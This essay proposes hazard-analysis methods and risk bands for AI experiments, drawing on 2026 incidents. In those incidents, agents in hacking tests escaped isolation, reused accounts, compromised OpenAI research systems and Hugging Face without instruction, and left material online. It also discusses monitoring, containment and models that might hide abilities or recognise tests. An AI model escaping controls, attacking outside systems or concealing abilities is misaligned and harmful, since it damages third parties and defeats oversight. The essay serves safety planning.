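Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries and suggested how AI companies could use each. The ten include checklists, risk matrices and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), but not HazOp. Koessler and Schuett concluded that the techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks, but that companies should still take the straightforward step of learning from other industries. Because the paper is a review of methods, it doesn't show how well any of them works on a real AI system.

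For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part or step can fail and what would follow. The interviews suggested that both methods could give some structure to work that was often disjointed, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. In *Beyond the ML Model* (also 2023), Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image systems. They found many of the hazards in how data, models, users and development teams interacted, and could identify them with little information about the model itself. That is encouraging for reviewers of new models, who may have little information about them.

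STPA starts from a diagram of who or what controls what, and of the information that comes back. For each command, the team then asks what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it when they shouldn't, if it came too early or too late, and if it stopped too soon or went on too long. Applied to the command "stop the run" in AISI's test, the questions give:

- not given: no monitor is watching, so nobody knows there is a reason to stop;
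- given wrongly: a false alarm ends a harmless run and wastes the result;
- given too late: the agent has already contacted a stranger;
- ended too soon: the agent stops, but what it left online is still there.

The last two of these happened. Some later agents found and reused accounts from an earlier run, and AISI then had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind. STPA seems to suit this incident better than HazOp, because hardly anything had departed from its intended setting. The connection was open and the filters were off, as AISI intended, but nobody received timely information about what the agents were doing.

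In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on a published safety argument for a hypothetical AI agent inside a company. The analysis identified causes that a less structured review could miss. Mylius also suggested that language models could do much of the analysis because the method is systematic. The result is useful, but a hypothetical case can't show whether the analysis would prevent an incident.

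Official guidance from 2026 contains similar ideas. *Securing AI testing environments* tells organisations to use threat modelling to work out how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access, which amounts to a what-if analysis with the parameters already chosen. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for American developers and testers, including steps that come after the last row of the table above. After stopping an agent, the organisation should verify and strengthen its containment before resuming, and notify the people affected and the government. The three agencies also count an agent's uninstructed actions as an incident if they violate an implicit limit. By that standard, the July case would still have been an incident even though AISI had not prohibited attacks on outsiders.

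### New parameters and guide words

Job hazard analysis transfers to AI with few changes, because people set up an experiment in steps and can list them. It can miss hazards in the middle row, "run", because during the run an agent may take thousands of steps that nobody can list in advance. What-if analysis transfers even more easily.

HazOp needs new parameters. Temperature and agitation could give way to network access, permissions, instructions, targets, reward, monitoring and running time. Most of the old guide words still make sense with these, and "as well as" already covers agents that help one another. But they describe settings that depart from a plan, and an agent can cause trouble while every setting is correct. At least two more would help:

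- "by another route", for an agent that reaches its goal in a way nobody intended;
- "mistaken for", for an agent that takes something real for a simulation, or the reverse.

The first would have made AISI's team ask what an agent might do when it got stuck. The second covers Mythos 5's mistake about the maintainer. It also covers a model that assumes everything is simulated, which can make a safety test misleading even when nobody is at risk.

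### The price of a review

All 122 of AISI's runs were versions of the same challenge, so one review could have covered them. If four people had spent two hours on it, that would have been eight hours of work, or about four minutes per run.

Responding to the incident took far more time and work. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. By the time iTnews reported on the incident, AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic's search after its own incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely. OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after its July incident, according to Fortune (2026).

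The time spent on reviews should be compared with the time lost to incidents across many experiments, because most reviewed experiments would have gone well anyway. Suppose an incident occupies ten people for eight weeks, or 3,200 person-hours. If each review took eight person-hours and always prevented such an incident, reviews would save more time than they took as long as more than one set-up in 400 would otherwise have led to one. If reviews prevented only half of these incidents, the threshold would be one in 200. These numbers are guesses, and they leave out harm to outsiders, which is the better reason to do a review. On these numbers, reviewing every hacking test with real internet access seems easily worthwhile, but reviewing thousands of small runs on an isolated computer in the same way probably isn't.

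A quick review will also miss things. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use, because long tasks are hard to test in a day. It argues for putting most of the effort into gradual introduction, live monitoring and repeated authorisation instead. That is sensible for behaviour that takes weeks to appear, but it doesn't justify skipping the review, since the open connection in July was visible before the first run.

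After one full review of a set-up, software could check the network before every run and confirm that the monitor is working and the reward has the right sign. People would meet again only when someone wanted to change the access, the safeguards or the task, or to put a more capable model into an old set-up.

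## Hazard bands for AI experiments

Researchers who can't give every AI experiment a full review need a quick way to decide which ones should get one. Chemists can use control banding for this. The largest AI developers have similar-looking level schemes, but the levels mostly describe models, and the same model can be fairly safe in one experiment and dangerous in another.

### The developers' levels in late 2026

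Anthropic published the first of these schemes in September 2023. It loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels and gave each level its own required controls. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic has since moved away from the biosafety approach. In October 2024 it stopped assigning levels to models and applied them only to groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it noted that its capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", since a model may be strong in one dangerous area and weak in another. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and stopped listing the controls future models would need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid".

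The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds, which a model reaches if it could:

- help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems;
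- automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, above all in AI itself.

For the first threshold, Anthropic has specific controls, including filters, limits on who may use a model without the filters, and rewards for people who find ways around them. For the others, it mostly describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that its models will not carry out such sabotage. It doesn't promise to meet these standards if other developers don't, because it thinks the world could become less safe if a careful company paused while others continued. GovAI thinks it is better to admit such limits than to retain commitments that nobody would follow.

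An argument can fit a particular model better than a standard list of controls can, but someone has to write it and someone else to judge it. Anthropic's scheme has therefore become less like control banding, which is useful mainly because people can look up the controls immediately.

Anthropic does cover some internal research in the reports it publishes every three to six months on the risks of its models. The reports include any unreleased model that does large-scale research without human involvement, and other unreleased models if they could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of such a model. None of the four thresholds is based on hacking ability, although the known cases of Claude entering outside systems happened during hacking tests.

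OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". Its main areas are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025. An internal OpenAI group recommends the safeguards. When the analysis was published, OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model. In 2026 it had such a model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it is given the right tools and access.

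OpenAI then isolated its work on Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored everything it did and required it to pass an alignment test before internal use. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in October the company also stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training. These are sensible controls, but many were not ready when OpenAI needed them. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra experiments were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. By contrast, a chemist who finds that a reagent belongs in level 4 can look up most of the precautions the same day.

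Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on what a model can do. Its "critical capability levels" mark the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The April 2026 version added a second kind of level, "tracked capability levels", in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it starts applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. At certain critical levels, the company also reviews the safety argument before a large internal rollout, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That review covers some internal use, but a small experiment would not trigger it.

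### Levels that come after the tests

A chemist can put tert-butyllithium in level 4 before opening the bottle, because the label warns that it ignites in air. An AI developer usually has to build and test a model before assigning it a level. In early August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and the company confirmed that level on 1 September. By then, its researchers had been working with the model for weeks.

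Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even harder to apply in advance. A model can reach it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Someone might predict such an acceleration but could confirm it only after it had begun.

Researchers know some things before they train a model, such as how much computing power they plan to use. OpenAI relies on legal limits on computing power in its Frontier Governance Framework, but not in its Preparedness Framework. Computing power is a little like the weight of a chemical, because researchers can plan and measure it. But 10 grams of white powder could be salt or an explosive, and computing power is likewise only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

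The person planning an experiment also knows whether the model will have internet access, whether its filters will be on and how many runs there will be. A band based partly on these facts can be assigned before work starts, as in chemistry.

### Why an experiment needs its own band

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows why assigning a hazard level to the model alone is not enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, in which models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being instructed to, systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

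Astra was not involved in the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Since Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the models that caused the incident had a lower rating or none. Perhaps OpenAI should have rated them higher, but the rating was only part of the problem, because the same models would have been much less dangerous with their safeguards on and no tools.

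The opposite mistake is to judge an experiment only by its set-up. The UK AI Security Institute had accepted open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved. An experiment's hazard band therefore has to reflect both the model and what people let it do.

OpenAI has partly done this. Since August it has required its strictest security for any experiment with Astra or a specialised hacking model, and for hacking experiments with any other model. It also requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Before the incident, the company focused its monitoring on internal use and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

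The following table is only an illustration of how experiment bands could work, and nobody has tested it. The researcher starts with what people know about the model:

| Band | What people know about the model | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is too weak to do serious harm, even if it behaves badly | Written plan; automatic check of network settings |
| 2 | Tests found some dangerous ability | Also: a colleague reviews the plan; somebody reads a sample of the output |
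| 3 | Nobody has tested it, or it has changed a lot since its last tests | Also: somebody outside the project reviews the plan; live monitoring; a few trial runs first |
| 4 | It has reached a developer's highest level, or evidence suggests that it might have | Also: a person on duty who can stop the run; approval from an outsider who can refuse |

The experiment then moves up one band for each of these conditions, to a maximum of 4:

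- the model can reach real people or systems outside the experiment;
- the researchers have switched off safeguards or might weaken them, for example by training the model on harmful data;
- there are more than ten times as many runs, or there is more than ten times as much training, as in the last experiment that somebody reviewed.

The last condition exists because small trials can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, ten trial runs will probably not reveal it, but 500 runs almost certainly will. Nothing moves an experiment down a band, so a good answer to one question can't cancel a bad answer to another, as it can in the scoring system for nanoparticles.

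Here are three experiments in these bands:

| Experiment | Starting band | Reasons to move up | Final band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small open model on insecure code and asking it questions, without tools | 1 | Training may weaken its safeguards | 2 |
| A hacking test of a model with some known hacking ability, with filters off and open internet access | 2 | Outside access; filters off | 4 |
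| The first hacking test of a new model, in a sandbox with filters off | 3 | Filters off | 4 |

The fine-tuned model might give malicious advice, but it is too weak for the advice to be much use to anyone. A colleague reading the plan could still ask whether the researchers intend to publish the model.

The hacking test with open internet access would drop to band 3 if the researchers allowed only the downloads the task needs. That gives them a reason to restrict the network while still designing the experiment. They would have much less reason if the band depended only on the model.

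The first test of a new model is hard to classify, because researchers run it partly to find out which band the model belongs in. The test belongs in band 4, the highest, because nobody knows what the model can do and its filters are off. Researchers could begin in band 3, with easy tasks and filters on, and switch the filters off only after reading the results. A test with filters on may underestimate the model's ability, so a reassuring result would not justify skipping band 4 precautions when the filters are off.

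### Untested models

The table puts an untested model in band 3 because the American Chemical Society puts a chemical of unknown toxicity in level 3. Developers have sometimes applied a similar rule. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and tightened its security before it was sure that the model was Critical.

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. This was a good response because the company took a precaution without first having to resolve the doubt.

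In both cases, the developer became cautious after testing the model, whereas the chemical rule would apply from the first run. As in chemistry, the rule would also give developers a reason to test, since a model with modest results could move from band 3 to band 2.

The rule could become a burden, though, because training changes a model all the time. If every new copy counted as untested, a developer would have to put most of its experiments in band 3 or 4, and people would soon look for ways around the rule. A laboratory would need to define how much change is "a lot", preferably with a number.

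### Jumps and gradual change

Anthropic used to have such numbers. Its early policy relied on a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that tests would show a problem while a model was still well short of a dangerous threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, so if a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

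The buffer would not help if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because nobody could confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that it had not designed some of its tests to establish a buffer. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its analysis. But progress is not always sudden. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic considered its strongest unreleased model at the time a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview.

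Jumps in ability are less of a problem if every new model starts in band 3, since researchers don't have to guess how large the jump was. But an ability could still appear partway through a long training run, so researchers would have to test saved copies of the model at fixed points and be ready to stop the run.

Gradual change calls for a different precaution. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full set of tests after effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Suppose a team makes four updates, each increasing effective compute by half:

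1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1

The updates together exceed the limit, though none comes near it alone, so the team has to compare each version with the last one it tested fully. Anthropic's current policy leaves more to judgement than a fourfold limit does, because the company publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

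Developers can also move a boundary after setting it. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The new wording may well be better, but changing a limit as models approach it looks bad even when the reasons are good. Anthropic does publish each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can judge them.

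### Developers who rate themselves

In chemistry, too, a principal investigator chooses the laboratory's band. But any chemist can check the band by looking up tert-butyllithium, whereas outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's tests on an unreleased model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports, and the group that advises OpenAI on safeguards is made up of the company's own leaders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April update, concludes that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

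Developers sometimes give ratings that cost them money. OpenAI delayed Astra and restricted its most powerful hacking tools. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. This is good evidence that developers don't always give in to commercial pressure, though pausing releases does not by itself stop internal experiments.

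Other ratings have changed too late to serve as a warning. SC Media reports that Anthropic raised its rating of one risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". It did so after its models had attacked real systems.

Outside reviewers could help. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Anthropic requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits important information, though the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request one at other times.

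These reviewers can't read the plan for every experiment. But several questions in the illustrative table, such as whether the network was open or the filters were off, have simple answers that software can record and an outsider can check later. Self-rating is therefore a smaller problem for an experiment's set-up than for the model's ability.

### False comfort from a low band

A low band can be worse than no band if it persuades people to stop monitoring an experiment. OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, and so was not monitoring it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even careful tests can produce a rating that is too low. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

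Using the strictest controls for every experiment would be expensive and would interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly stop long tasks, including ones unrelated to hacking. Researchers who lose a day's work this way may look for ways to disable the safeguards.

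A solution with less overhead is to treat the band as a minimum and check some low-band experiments at random. If a laboratory monitored one such run in 20, and each monitored run had the overhead OpenAI estimated, the average overhead would be about 1%. The laboratory would also find out how often it had put an experiment in too low a band.
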